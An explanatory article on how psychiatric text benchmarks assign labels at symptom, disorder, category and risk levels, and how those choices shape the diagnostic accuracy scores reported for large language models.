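# Label levels in psychiatric language benchmarks and what LLM diagnosis scores measure

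## How psychiatric diagnosis is organised and where benchmarks attach their labels

Psychiatric language benchmarks are collections of texts about people's mental health on which researchers test large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The texts range from Reddit posts to hospital records. Each carries a label, such as "insomnia" or "recurrent depressive disorder", which the benchmark's makers treat as the correct answer (the reference label). Researchers compare the model's answer with this label and publish a score.

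Benchmark labels can be broad or specific, and the level of detail greatly affects the score. *MentalSeek-Dx* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, on 712 hospital records. The model chose the right broad group of disorders for 81% of the records but the right disorder for only 60%. Either figure could be reported as its accuracy at psychiatric diagnosis.

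### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

For most psychiatric conditions, no blood test or brain scan can confirm the diagnosis. Clinicians rely on what the patient reports (such as sadness, poor sleep or hearing voices), what they observe during the interview (such as slow speech or agitation), and often information from relatives and old records. Laboratory tests mainly help rule out physical causes, such as an underactive thyroid, which can look much like depression.

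The clinician then compares this picture with diagnostic criteria, a manual's rules for a disorder. These specify which symptoms are required, how many, how long they must last, how much they must impair daily life, and which other explanations rule the disorder out. For a depressive episode, the current international manual requires at least five of ten symptoms, one of which must be depressed mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The symptoms must be present most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. Several disorders can often explain the same complaints, and choosing between them is called differential diagnosis.

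### The two manuals

Clinicians take their criteria from two manuals. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders, whose fifth edition, DSM-5, appeared in 2013. A text revision, DSM-5-TR, followed in 2022. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which covers all of medicine and has one chapter on mental disorders. WHO's member states approved the eleventh revision, ICD-11, in May 2019, and it came into force for health statistics in January 2022.

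Scottish clinicians have begun to diagnose with ICD-11 even where their data systems still collect ICD-10 codes (Reed, *Development and Innovation in the ICD-11 Chapter on Mental, Behavioural and Neurodevelopmental Disorders*). Research datasets have been slower to adopt ICD-11. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 text datasets and lists DSM-IV, DSM-5, ICD-9 and ICD-10 among the instruments used to label them, but no dataset that uses ICD-11.

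The manuals also differ in how precisely they state their rules. DSM-5 lists criteria with symptom counts and durations. For ICD-11, WHO's working groups instead wrote "essential features", the characteristics that a clinician could reasonably expect in every case (Reed, First and colleagues, 2019, *Innovations and changes in the ICD-11 classification of mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders*). The groups left out exact cut-offs unless research or another strong reason supported them.

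DSM-5 and ICD-11 define post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) very differently. DSM-5 lists 20 symptoms in four groups, and Reed cites a calculation that 636,120 combinations of them qualify for the diagnosis. ICD-11 requires three symptoms after an extremely threatening event: reliving it as if it were happening now, avoiding reminders, and a lasting sense of threat. These must persist for at least several weeks and significantly impair functioning.

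Some critics expected the looser wording to inflate the number of diagnoses. Reed, who worked on the revision at WHO, responds with survey data in which ICD-11 produced about as many PTSD diagnoses as DSM-5 and fewer than ICD-10. But similar totals can include different people, and benchmarks score answers case by case, so the choice of manual can still change which answer counts as right.

### How ICD codes nest

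WHO's ICD-10 classifies disorders using nested codes. A letter and two digits stand for a condition or a small group of related conditions, such as F33 for recurrent depressive disorder. A further digit after a decimal point subdivides these, so F33.1 is recurrent depressive disorder with a current episode of moderate severity. Neighbouring codes form a "block", such as F30 to F39 for mood disorders, and blocks make up chapters, according to WHO's instruction manual for that revision, *ICD 10 2nd ed volume2*.

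ICD-11 codes have four characters before the point. In 6A71, the code for recurrent depressive disorder, the 6 stands for the chapter on mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders. The second character is always a letter, which distinguishes the code from an ICD-10 one. The third is always a digit, which WHO requires to keep codes from spelling undesirable words. Characters after the point give the subtype, with Y reserved for "other specified" and Z for "unspecified".

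The broad group is harder to identify from an ICD-11 code, because different groups share the same first characters. Schizophrenia (6A20) and autism spectrum disorder (6A02) both start with 6A, as mood disorders do, but neither is a mood disorder. Mood disorders are again a block, and WHO gives blocks no diagnostic code because it intends them only for aggregated statistics. A psychiatrist therefore cannot record "mood disorders" as an ICD-11 diagnosis. The closest option is the residual code for an unspecified mood disorder. Some benchmarks nevertheless require the block name as the answer.

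### One patient at every level

Take an invented record from an outpatient clinic:

> A 41-year-old teacher reports that for five weeks she has felt low for most of every day and has lost all interest in the choir she used to love. She wakes at four, eats little and cannot concentrate on her pupils' essays. She still teaches, but she is weeks behind with her marking and has stopped seeing friends. She has thought several times that she would be better off dead, but she has made no plan and has never harmed herself. Six years ago she had a similar spell that lasted three months, and she recovered fully. She has never had a period of unusually high mood or energy. She reports no voices or strange beliefs. Thyroid function is normal.

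| Level | Label for this record | What in the record settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Depressed mood, loss of interest, insomnia, reduced appetite, poor concentration, thoughts of death | One phrase for each |
| Subtype | 6A71.1, current episode moderate, without psychotic symptoms | How far she still functions; no delusions or hallucinations |
| Disorder | 6A71, recurrent depressive disorder | Number and duration of symptoms, the earlier episode, no mania |
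| Category | Mood disorders | Anything that places her somewhere in the group |

She has six of the ten symptoms, one more than a depressive episode requires. WHO's definition of the disorder, on Find-A-Code's *6A71 Recurrent depressive disorder*, also requires at least two depressive episodes, separated by several months without significant mood disturbance, and no manic, hypomanic or mixed episode at any time. For the subtype, CISMeF's *Recurrent depressive disorder, current episode moderate, without psychotic symptoms* adds the severity of the current episode and the absence of delusions and hallucinations. Benchmarks seldom use the level between disorder and category, the block of depressive disorders, which runs from 6A70 to 6A7Z. Find-A-Code's *Depressive disorders* also lists dysthymic disorder, a milder and longer-lasting depression, in this block.

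Changing the patient's history can change the disorder label but leave the symptom and category labels the same. Without the sentence about the spell six years ago, her disorder becomes 6A70, single episode depressive disorder. If the record included a fortnight, some years ago, in which she barely slept, emptied her savings account and was hospitalised, convinced that she would save the school system, the disorder would be 6A60, bipolar type I disorder. All three diagnoses are mood disorders under ICD-11, though DSM-5 places bipolar and depressive disorders in separate chapters. A model that answered "mood disorders" for all three would get full marks for category but miss a difference that directly affects treatment, because psychiatrists avoid giving antidepressants alone to people with bipolar type I disorder.

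Only the upper levels are nested. Every case of 6A71 is by definition a mood disorder, so the disorder determines the category. Symptoms don't determine the disorder in the same way. Insomnia, for example, occurs in depression, mania, PTSD and people with no disorder, and getting from a set of symptoms to a diagnosis requires a rule about counts, durations and exclusions.

### Why risk stands apart

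Suicide risk labels do not belong to any level of this ladder. An annotator might grade the teacher's risk as low because she has thoughts of death but no plan or history of self-harm. A man with schizophrenia or someone with no diagnosis could receive the same grade, while another patient with 6A71 might be in immediate danger.

Both manuals also code suicidality separately from mental disorders. ICD-11 codes suicidal ideation as MB26.A, which covers everything from thinking that one would be better off dead to making elaborate plans. Find-A-Code's *MB26.A Suicidal ideation* lists "suicide risk" as a synonym. The code is in chapter 21, which covers symptoms, signs and clinical findings, while mental disorders are in chapter 6. DSM-5-TR added codes for suicidal behaviour and for self-injury without suicidal intent, and Psychiatric News' *Facts About DSM-5-TR* notes that clinicians can use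 them without any other diagnosis. The American Psychiatric Association's *About DSM* calls them symptom codes.

Risk overlaps with the symptom level, since recurrent thoughts of death count towards a depressive episode. The same sentence in the teacher's record could therefore get a symptom label in one dataset and a risk label in another. But grading risk perfectly would not show that a model can tell 6A71 from 6A60.

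### Twelve benchmarks compared

Sun and colleagues compare their MentalDx Bench with eleven other benchmarks. The table below uses their classification and is ordered by level. The last column appears to count conditions rather than labels, because ReDSM5, in which annotators marked the DSM-5 symptoms of depression in Reddit posts, has a 1 there.

| Benchmark | Text type | Subject | Level | Conditions |
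|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | Narrative | Depression | Symptom | 2 |
| ReDSM5 | Narrative | Depression | Symptom | 1 |
| MPDD | Narrative | Depression | Symptom | 1 |
| EmoDep | Clinical note | Depression | Symptom | 1 |
| CLPsych | Narrative | Suicide | Risk | 1 |
| MindSET | Narrative | Mental health | Stratification | 7 |
| CRADLE Bench | Narrative | Mental health | Stratification | 7 |
| ANGST | Narrative | Mood | Stratification | 2 |
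| IMHI | Narrative | Mood | Stratification | 9 |
| SMHD | Narrative | Psychiatry | Disorder | 9 |
| PsychiatryBench | Book | Psychiatry | Category and disorder | 50 |
| MentalDx Bench | Electronic health record | Psychiatry | Category and disorder | 76 |

"Narrative" here includes both Reddit posts and D4, a set of Chinese conversations modelled on a diagnostic interview for depression. Of the twelve benchmarks, only EmoDep and MentalDx Bench use the kind of text clinicians write about patients, and half cover just one or two conditions.

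Sun and colleagues do not define "stratification" in their main text. Judging by the four benchmarks given that label, it means sorting texts into broad condition groups, such as posts by people with depression and posts by people with anxiety, without checking each person against a diagnostic manual's criteria. Not all four fit this meaning closely. CRADLE Bench, going by its subtitle, tests detection of mental health crises and safety risks, which makes it more like CLPsych than MindSET.

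Datasets from outside social media also tend to focus on depression, which appears in 33 of the 45 that Puspo and colleagues reviewed. About half of the datasets in their overview have only two labels, typically a condition and its absence. These labels can look like disorder labels without being so, because "depression" is assigned in some of these datasets by a psychiatrist using DSM criteria, and in others from a questionnaire score, the writer's own statement, or a keyword search.

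Authors also use "category" for different levels of diagnosis. For Sun and colleagues, the teacher's category is mood disorders and her disorder is 6A71. In WHO's usage, 6A71 is itself a category, and WHO's *International Classification of Diseases* (2020) counts 162 "four-character categories" in the chapter on mental disorders. Reed likewise lists bipolar type II disorder among the new "categories" of ICD-11 and calls the broad groups "groupings". A reader who takes "category accuracy" in WHO's sense when a paper uses Sun and colleagues' sense would think the model was scored on identifying the specific disorder, which is harder than identifying the broad group. Sun and colleagues' usage is more convenient for reading scores because it has a separate word for each level.

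### The measures behind the scores

Suppose a model reads 100 posts, 10 of them by people with depression. It flags 12 posts, 8 of them correctly, and misses 2. Accuracy is the share of all posts the model classifies correctly. Here it is 94%, which is less impressive than it sounds because a model that never flagged anything would reach 90%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are by people with depression, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of posts by people with depression that the model flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%.

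F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. In the example, it is 0.73 for "depressed" and 0.97 for "not depressed". Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 values for all labels, here 0.85, so a rare label weighs as much as a common one. The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely the model's yes and no answers match the true ones, from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1. It uses all four kinds of outcome and is 0.70 in the example. F1 is common where one text can carry several labels, as with the teacher's six symptoms, while a benchmark with a single disorder per record can report plain accuracy.

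Kappa measures the agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce. In the example, the model and the labels would agree on 80.4% of the posts by chance, so kappa is (94 − 80.4) / (100 − 80.4), or 0.69. Researchers mostly use kappa to compare human raters. Reed reports that when pairs of clinicians applied the ICD-11 rules to the same patients in WHO's field studies, kappa ranged from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder.

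## What symptom labels measure

To create symptom labels, researchers choose a unit of text, a list of symptoms and people to label the text. They also need rules for symptoms that the writer denies, had years ago or describes in someone else.

### Units, lists and annotators

A symptom label can apply to a sentence, a post or a whole interview. In *DepreSym*, Pérez and Parapar (2023) had annotators judge 21,580 Reddit sentences one at a time. PRIMATE, a set of 2,003 Reddit posts from 2022, has labels for whole posts, so a model can get a label right without finding the relevant passage. Interview studies usually use one rating per symptom for a conversation of half an hour or more.

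The list of symptoms usually comes from a questionnaire or a manual. DepreSym uses the 21 items of the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II), which patients fill in themselves, and PRIMATE uses the nine items of a shorter questionnaire, the PHQ-9. PsySym's list covers more than depression, with 38 symptoms across seven disorders, according to *Learning Evidence of Depression Symptoms via Prompt Induction* (2026). The same text can be positive on one list and negative on another. For example, the BDI-II includes irritability, but DSM-5's nine symptoms of depression in adults do not.

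Annotators range from crowd workers to senior psychiatrists. Five crowd workers labelled PRIMATE, and mental health professionals did some checking. A psychologist and two computer scientists labelled DepreSym.

### Denied, past and other people's symptoms

"No trouble sleeping", "I had insomnia as a student" and "my husband can't sleep" all mention a sleep problem, but none shows that the writer has one now. Medical text processing has long checked separately whether the text negates a condition, whether the condition is recent, and whether it belongs to the patient or someone else. The ConText algorithm, which *ContextD* adapts for Dutch medical records, makes all three checks.

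Psychiatric datasets differ in how they label mentions of symptoms that are not the writer's own. In DepreSym, a sentence counts only if it is on topic and gives explicit information about the writer's own state, so "Low electrolytes can cause a person to feel low on energy" does not count as loss of energy. Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias (2024), in *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why*, found that 18 of 170 PRIMATE posts described another person's symptom. They flagged these posts but otherwise labeled them like the rest, so a post about a depressed partner could be positive in their data and negative in DepreSym.

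A denied symptom also differs from one that never came up. *DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviews conducted by LLMs, sorts symptoms into confirmed, denied and unknown. A patient who denies ever having had a manic episode gives the clinician evidence against bipolar disorder that the clinician would lack if nobody had asked.

### How far annotators agree

Pérez and Parapar's three annotators first marked sentences for three symptoms, with a median kappa of only 0.38. After meeting to settle ambiguities, they marked the same sentences again and reached 0.55. The median across all 21 symptoms was 0.58, which is moderate agreement even though the annotators had discussed the rules.

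The way researchers settle the remaining disagreements also affects model scores. In a 2023 test on DepreSym, the same GPT-4 answers had a kappa of 0.38 with labels that required all three annotators to mark a sentence, and 0.57 with labels that required only two.

Agreement also depends on what annotators have to judge. *Integrating Natural Language Processing in Child and Adolescent Mental Health Services Research* reports a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, of 0.58 for emotional problems and 0.33 for cognitive ones in notes from English child and adolescent services. *Two-Stage Extraction of Clinical Course Information From Psychiatric Discharge Summaries* reports higher agreement, a kappa of 0.78, between two annotators. They marked events such as hospital admissions as well as symptoms, and agreed most often on explicit statements of time.

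Disagreement can be much greater when the original annotators lacked clinical training. In Milintsevich and colleagues' study, a co-author who was a clinical psychology intern relabelled 170 PRIMATE posts for loss of interest. She used "mentioned" for posts that talk about the symptom without showing its duration or intensity, and "answerable" for posts with clear evidence. She counted "I have no drive to do anything" as only a mention because it does not show that the writer used to be interested in things. Kappa between the original labels and hers was 0.09 for "mentioned" and 0.03 for "answerable", which is close to chance. She found clear evidence in 9% of the relabelled posts that PRIMATE had marked with loss of interest. The error rate across PRIMATE is probably lower, because the researchers had selected posts on which a model disagreed with at least one original label.

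### ReDSM5

*ReDSM5* (Bao, Pérez and Parapar, 2025) is a more careful attempt at the same kind of task. It uses 1,484 full Reddit posts reconstructed from the DepreSym sentences. A licensed psychologist read every post, with the older BDI-II labels visible as hints, and marked the sentences that supported or contradicted any of the nine DSM-5 symptoms of depression, writing a short clinical reason for each decision. The paper reports no agreement figure for the new labels, which depend on one person's judgement.

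The psychologist found depressed mood 328 times and worthlessness 311 times, but changes in appetite only 44 times and psychomotor changes (visibly slowed or agitated movement) 35 times. Another 392 posts contained none of the nine symptoms. Many of the typical words in these posts come from games and fandom, so a model could probably rule out some of the posts by subject alone.

Bao and colleagues report an average of 1.39 symptoms per post, but their counts for the nine symptoms add up to 1,292, or 0.87 per post. The higher figure fits the number of annotations per post if those that mark a symptom as absent are included. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) counted 2,058 annotations of both kinds in the file.

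Bao and colleagues' best model was a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, trained on 80% of the posts. It reached a macro F1 of 0.49 and an accuracy of 45% at listing a post's symptoms. BERT, an older type of language model, reached 0.36 and 41%.

Scores on ReDSM5 have since risen above 90%, but on an easier task. In *Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition*, Li, Barata and colleagues (2026) used only sentences that the psychologist had already marked with a single symptom. The models had to name that symptom. A small model trained for the task labeled 93.4% of the 324 test sentences correctly, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model labeled 80.9% correctly without training on the data.

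A system can name the symptom a sentence is about without knowing whether the writer has it. For example, Li and colleagues' system assigned the sentence "I'm already happy with who I am and what I do" to worthlessness, then marked the symptom as absent. Their best model was 78.0% accurate at deciding between present and absent. Always answering "present" would have been 75.3% accurate, since the symptom was present in 244 of the 324 sentences. In the run they examined in detail, the model marked 51 of the 80 absent symptoms as present. Accuracy over both steps together was 73.1%.

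### Models and clinicians rating the same interviews

A clinician can ask about symptoms that the writer of a Reddit post may not mention. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on clinical interviews. A trained actor played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia in three unscripted interviews of 24 to 33 minutes. Raters marked each of the 100 symptoms in the AMDP system, a standard checklist in German-speaking psychiatry, as present, absent or not assessable.

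The reference labels came from three senior psychiatrists who train others in the system. They rated each video separately, then discussed it until all three agreed. Ten LLMs, chosen from a November 2025 leaderboard, read transcripts, while 108 clinicians from three German hospitals watched the full recordings. Most of the clinicians were still in specialist training, and pairs of clinicians gave the same rating on an average of 65% of items.

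GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 72% accuracy. The clinicians averaged 68%, ranging individually from 36% to 89%. GPT-5.1 scored higher than the clinicians on depression (81% to 79%), mania (76% to 68%) and schizophrenia (60% to 58%), but none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Lenz and colleagues chose the model and settings using the same three interviews, which they acknowledge inflates the result.

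The comparison also favours the model because GPT-5.1's answers were majority votes over three runs, while the 68% is an average over individual clinicians. When Lenz and colleagues took the clinicians' most common answer for each item, the clinicians made 69 errors in 300 ratings (77% correct) and GPT-5.1 made 84 (72% correct).

Of the clinicians' 69 errors, 44 were definite ratings for symptoms that the experts considered not assessable. GPT-5.1 more often called a symptom not assessable when the experts had marked it absent, partly because it had only text. Nine AMDP items, such as blunted affect (reduced emotional expression) and motor restlessness, depend on observation, and the model got all nine wrong in the schizophrenia interview. Without these items, its accuracy there rises from 60% to 66%. But it also used "not assessable" more often than the clinicians on the other 91 items,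 so the missing video does not fully explain this pattern.

### Severity ratings for people at risk of schizophrenia

Some symptom ratings also grade severity. The Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale (BPRS) has 24 items, each scored from 1 (absent) to 7. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores*, Chen, Horga and Escola (2026) used OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025) to infer these scores from interviews with 409 people at clinical high risk of schizophrenia. People in this group typically have mild or brief psychotic symptoms but no psychotic disorder. Human raters had scored the same people on the BPRS in a separate assessment.

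Some interviews followed a set of questions about psychotic experiences (the PSYCHS interview), and others were open conversations. Neither type was designed to cover the BPRS. Chen and colleagues compared the results for English transcripts with Hafkenscheid's 1993 study of human raters. Concordance is the share of ratings that differ by at most one point, and the table gives the median across items. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures agreement on numerical scores, where 1 is perfect agreement.

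| Ratings | Correlation of total scores | Median concordance | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters, 1993 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| o3-mini, PSYCHS interviews | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| o3-mini, open interviews | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that o3-mini approaches human reliability on the PSYCHS interviews, but the concordance figures are weak support for this. Concordance was higher for the open interviews, where o3-mini underestimated the average total score (28 instead of 38). An average of 38 over 24 items is about 1.6 per item, so a rater who marked every symptom as absent would probably be within one point most of the time.

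The ICC is more informative, but it has several versions. Chen and colleagues use the version for averaged ratings, which gives higher values than the version for a single rating. With two raters, an averaged ICC of 0.73 corresponds to about 0.57 for a single rating. Hafkenscheid did not specify a version, so the human figure of 0.70 could be comparable with either 0.73 or 0.57.

For the 153 patients with at least two assessments, using the previous total score as the prediction gave a typical error of 7.2 points. o3-mini did worse than that with only the current transcript, but its error was 6.3 points when Chen and colleagues also gave it the previous transcript and scores.

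As in the AMDP study, agreement with the human scores depended on the type of symptom. The model's scores were closer to the human ones for symptoms that patients report, such as hallucinations, than for those an interviewer observes. On the PSYCHS interviews, it underestimated anxiety and depression and overestimated disorganised thinking.

### What a high score leaves open

A model with a high score on ReDSM5 can recognise symptoms of depression described in people's own words. This is useful because people rarely use DSM-5 terms, but it is a small part of diagnosis.

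Li and colleagues instruct their model not to require the duration, severity or impairment on which a diagnosis depends, so brief or mild expressions of a symptom can count. This is reasonable for labelling sentences, since a single sentence seldom contains such details, but it means "I felt hopeless last night" and a report of two months of hopelessness can get the same label.

As in the teacher's case, the same symptom labels can fit different disorders. One ReDSM5 post describes starting something that the excerpt doesn't name, then feeling "filled with energy" and getting a lot done for two or three months. Then everything went downhill, and the writer now has low moods, poor concentration and trouble sleeping, all of which the psychologist marked as present. These symptoms could come from a depressive disorder, from whatever the writer started taking or doing, or from bipolar disorder,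 if the energetic months were a manic or hypomanic episode. A clinician would ask about those months first, but none of the three labels covers them.

### Checking the evidence behind an answer

A wrong diagnosis can result from a missed symptom, a miscount, a wrong duration or a neglected exclusion, and the label alone does not show which. A wrong symptom label can usually be traced to one passage. In Li and colleagues' results, the model most often confused psychomotor changes with fatigue and depressed mood, which suggests where more examples would help. *ADAPTS* (2026) similarly proposes rating interviews symptom by symptom so that clinicians can audit each score.

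Models can also give the right label for the wrong reason. A model might correctly mark insomnia in the teacher's record but cite a sleeping pill that the record never mentions. A written rationale, a short explanation that points to the evidence, lets a reader catch this.

Scoring rationales automatically is difficult. Bao and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B write explanations for ReDSM5 and measured how close they were in meaning to the psychologist's. The average similarity was 0.78, and they treated scores above 0.75 as near-paraphrases. Li and colleagues got 0.60 for their own system's explanations, even though they included only cases where its answers were correct. The two studies used different systems and different similarity models, so the gap does not show which explanations were better. Similarity scores are also a poor test of evidence, because "she sleeps badly" and "she sleeps well"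 have similar wording but opposite meanings.

A psychiatrist among Li and colleagues rated 32 explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which answers were correct. Explanations averaged 3.5 for fit with DSM-5 when the answer was correct and 2.1 when it was wrong, so even correct answers often came with mediocre reasons. The psychiatrist's comments also identified the source of some errors. In one case, the first step had filed a sentence about a suicide attempt under an unrelated symptom, and the second step could only accept or reject that symptom. In another, the psychiatrist disagreed with the ReDSM5 label itself. An accuracy score would have revealed neither problem, though this was a small check by a single co-author.

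Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, had open-weight models score symptoms from PSYCHS interviews and summarize the evidence for each score. Two experts read a tenth of the summaries by the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, and judged 93% of them fully accurate. Another 2.7% included an invented detail that affected the score, usually that a symptom was distressing or disrupted daily life. The scoring guide mentions distress and impairment, but the interviewees had not reported them.

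The experts also examined the 15 cases in which a model's scores differed most from the researchers'. In eight, the model had treated ordinary experiences, such as mistrust after being bullied, as symptoms. In four, it had counted a symptom that belonged under another heading, and in one it had misread the situation. In the remaining two, the experts thought the model's score was right given the transcript, and that the researchers had probably drawn on information outside it.

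## What risk and severity labels measure

Risk labels grade how likely someone is to come to harm, and severity labels grade how ill they are. Neither identifies a condition; "severe", for example, can describe depression, anxiety or psychosis.

Researchers often mix risk and severity grades with diagnoses. The dataset review by Puspo and colleagues lists suicidality in its mental disorders column, next to depression and schizophrenia. Most people who die by suicide do have an identifiable condition, such as depression or substance use disorder. But most people with depression do not die by suicide, so the diagnosis alone does not establish a person's suicide risk.

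A diagnosis can also include severity. In the teacher's subtype, 6A71.1, the last digit means "moderate". *PsychBench* (2025) asked models for detailed ICD-10 codes. Mistakes about severity made up 11% of the diagnostic errors, and misjudged symptoms made up 64%.

### Severity and suicide risk in D4

*D4* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2022) grades depression and suicide risk separately for the same patients. A chatbot asked volunteers fixed questions about their symptoms, which produced 478 anonymous profiles. Crowd workers then acted out consultations based on the profiles, one playing the doctor and one the patient. Psychiatrists and psychotherapists removed conversations that fell short of clinical standards. They gave each of the remaining 1,339 one grade for depression and one for suicide risk (none, mild, moderate or severe) and summarized the symptoms.

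The labels for D4's conversations are the two grades. Annotators also tagged 13 symptoms, but only in the summaries, and Yao and colleagues used those tags to check summaries written by models. So Sun and colleagues are only partly right to list D4 as a symptom benchmark.

In the profiles, a person's grades for depression and suicide risk can differ substantially. Of the 478 people, 214 had some degree of depression and 140 had some degree of suicide risk, so at least 74 had depression without suicide risk. One is a 21-year-old student who has lost interest in everything, cannot concentrate and feels worthless. The clinicians graded his depression as moderate and his suicide risk as none.

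Counting symptoms is not enough to determine severity either. Summaries for moderate and severe patients contained the same number of symptoms on average, and Yao and colleagues conclude that finer grading also requires the duration and severity of each symptom.

They tested BERT, BART and CPT, three language models that predate ChatGPT. The table shows the best F1 for each task, averaged over the grades in proportion to their frequency.

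| Task | Any or none | Four grades |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, from the conversation | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Depression, from the clinician's summary | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Suicide risk, from the conversation | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The higher scores from summaries should be read with caution because the clinicians who wrote the summaries also assigned the grades, and their wording may reveal the grade. Suicide risk may look easier to classify than depression partly because 71% of the profiles had no suicide risk. The models also read only the middle 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of conversations that averaged about 880, so they may have missed some questions about suicide, which tended to come late. Yao and colleagues warn that the language of people acting as patients is not enough to classify depression.

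### Suicide risk in CLPsych 2019

CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, runs shared tasks in which teams build systems for the same data. For the 2019 task, Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues (2019), in *CLPsych 2019 Shared Task*, used posts by 621 Reddit users who had written in r/SuicideWatch, a peer-support forum. Annotators gave each user one of four grades:

- **None:** no evidence of risk.
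- **Low:** some possible risk factors, but not much of a risk.
- **Moderate:** a possible genuine risk of an attempt.
- **Severe:** a high risk of an attempt in the near future.

They considered thoughts of suicide, feelings such as hopelessness, access to a method, and circumstances such as earlier attempts or isolation.

Experts agreed well on the risk grades (Krippendorff's alpha 0.81) and crowd workers less well (0.55). Zirikly and colleagues nevertheless used the crowd workers' grades as reference labels, partly because it would be easier to collect more of them for later tasks. A system could therefore lose marks for agreeing with the experts. When the crowd workers erred, they tended to overestimate the risk.

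The winning system reached a macro F1 of 0.48. In a harder version, teams had to screen people using only their posts outside r/SuicideWatch, and the winner reached 0.27. All of these systems predate today's LLMs.

The grades also record readers' judgements, since nobody knew which users later attempted suicide. Even asking people directly about suicidal thoughts does not predict suicidality effectively, according to a review of 70 studies cited by Zirikly and colleagues. Among patients who died by suicide and were not in psychiatric treatment, 80% had denied such thoughts when a general practitioner asked.

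### Why ordered grades need ordered scoring

Plain accuracy treats calling a severe case moderate and calling it safe as equally wrong. Suppose two models grade the same 100 invented users and differ only on the 20 severe cases. Each row shows how many users received each answer.

| Correct grade | None | Low | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, both models | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low, both models | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
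| Moderate, both models | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Severe, model A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Severe, model B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Model B tells ten people at severe risk that they are safe. Model A places the same ten only one grade too low.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Macro F1 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.96 | 0.65 |
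| Accuracy at separating none or low from moderate or severe | 100% | 90% |

Macro F1 is even higher for model B, because its errors fall into the large "none" group, where they reduce precision less. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the answer and the correct grade, with grades numbered from 0 to 3, so an error of three grades counts nine times as much as an error of one. Weighted kappa uses the same penalties and corrects for chance agreement. The last row shows a measure that Zirikly and colleagues reported as "urgent" alongside macro F1.

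Squared error is also limited because it treats the grades as evenly spaced and ignores the direction of an error. A model that called ten safe users severe would also score 0.90.

### Self-states and well-being in CLPsych 2025

The 2025 task used squared error, but its labels had changed from suicide risk to the writer's social, occupational and psychological functioning. Two master's students in clinical psychology scored Reddit posts for functioning from 1 to 10 (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task*). They agreed well on the 23 posts that both scored (ICC 0.79). Like suicide risk, low functioning can occur with any disorder.

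Teams used LLMs, many of them small, to predict the scores for 94 posts. The table shows mean squared error for the two teams with the most instructive results and for a baseline that always predicted 7, the most common score in the training data.

| System | All posts | Minimal impairment (7–10) | Serious impairment (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BULUSI | 1.92 | 0.65 | 3.04 |
| BLUE | 2.26 | 2.06 | 1.41 |
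| Always 7 | 7.30 | 0.47 | 19.20 |

BULUSI won overall, but BLUE was the most accurate on the posts that matter most for safety. On posts with minimal impairment, a baseline that always answered 7 scored better than every team, so a system can do well on an average over many mild cases and still be useless for serious ones.

In another part of the task, systems had to find passages that showed adaptive or maladaptive "self-states", meaning helpful or harmful patterns of feeling, thinking and behaving. Sun and colleagues list CLPsych as a suicide-risk benchmark, but the paper they cite for it is an entry in this task. Kim (2025), in *A Baseline for Self-state Identification and Classification in Mental Health Data*, used a compressed version of Gemma 2 9B and came third of 14 with a recall of 0.579. The best team reached 0.64. Recall here is the average similarity between each passage the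 annotators marked and the most similar passage in the system's output, so these figures are not the share of passages found.

Adaptive passages were harder to find, and they can look like symptoms. In one of Kim's examples, crying counted as adaptive because it expressed healthy sadness. A symptom annotator might mark the same passage as depressed mood.

The 2026 task adds changes over time (Ali, Tseriotou et al., 2026, *Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task*). According to *CUNY at CLPsych 2026* (2026), systems rate how strongly each self-state is present on a scale of 1 to 5. They also look for sudden changes in well-being ("switches") and gradual intensification of mood ("escalations"), neither of which a single post can show.

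### Current and past crises in CRADLE Bench

In *CRADLE Bench*, Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) labelled Reddit posts for seven kinds of crisis: active suicidal ideation, passive suicidal ideation, self-harm, domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment and child abuse. The last four are things other people do to the writer, and none of the seven is a disorder. Each label is either "ongoing" or "past", because a current danger needs a faster response than a past one. If both apply, the label is "ongoing".

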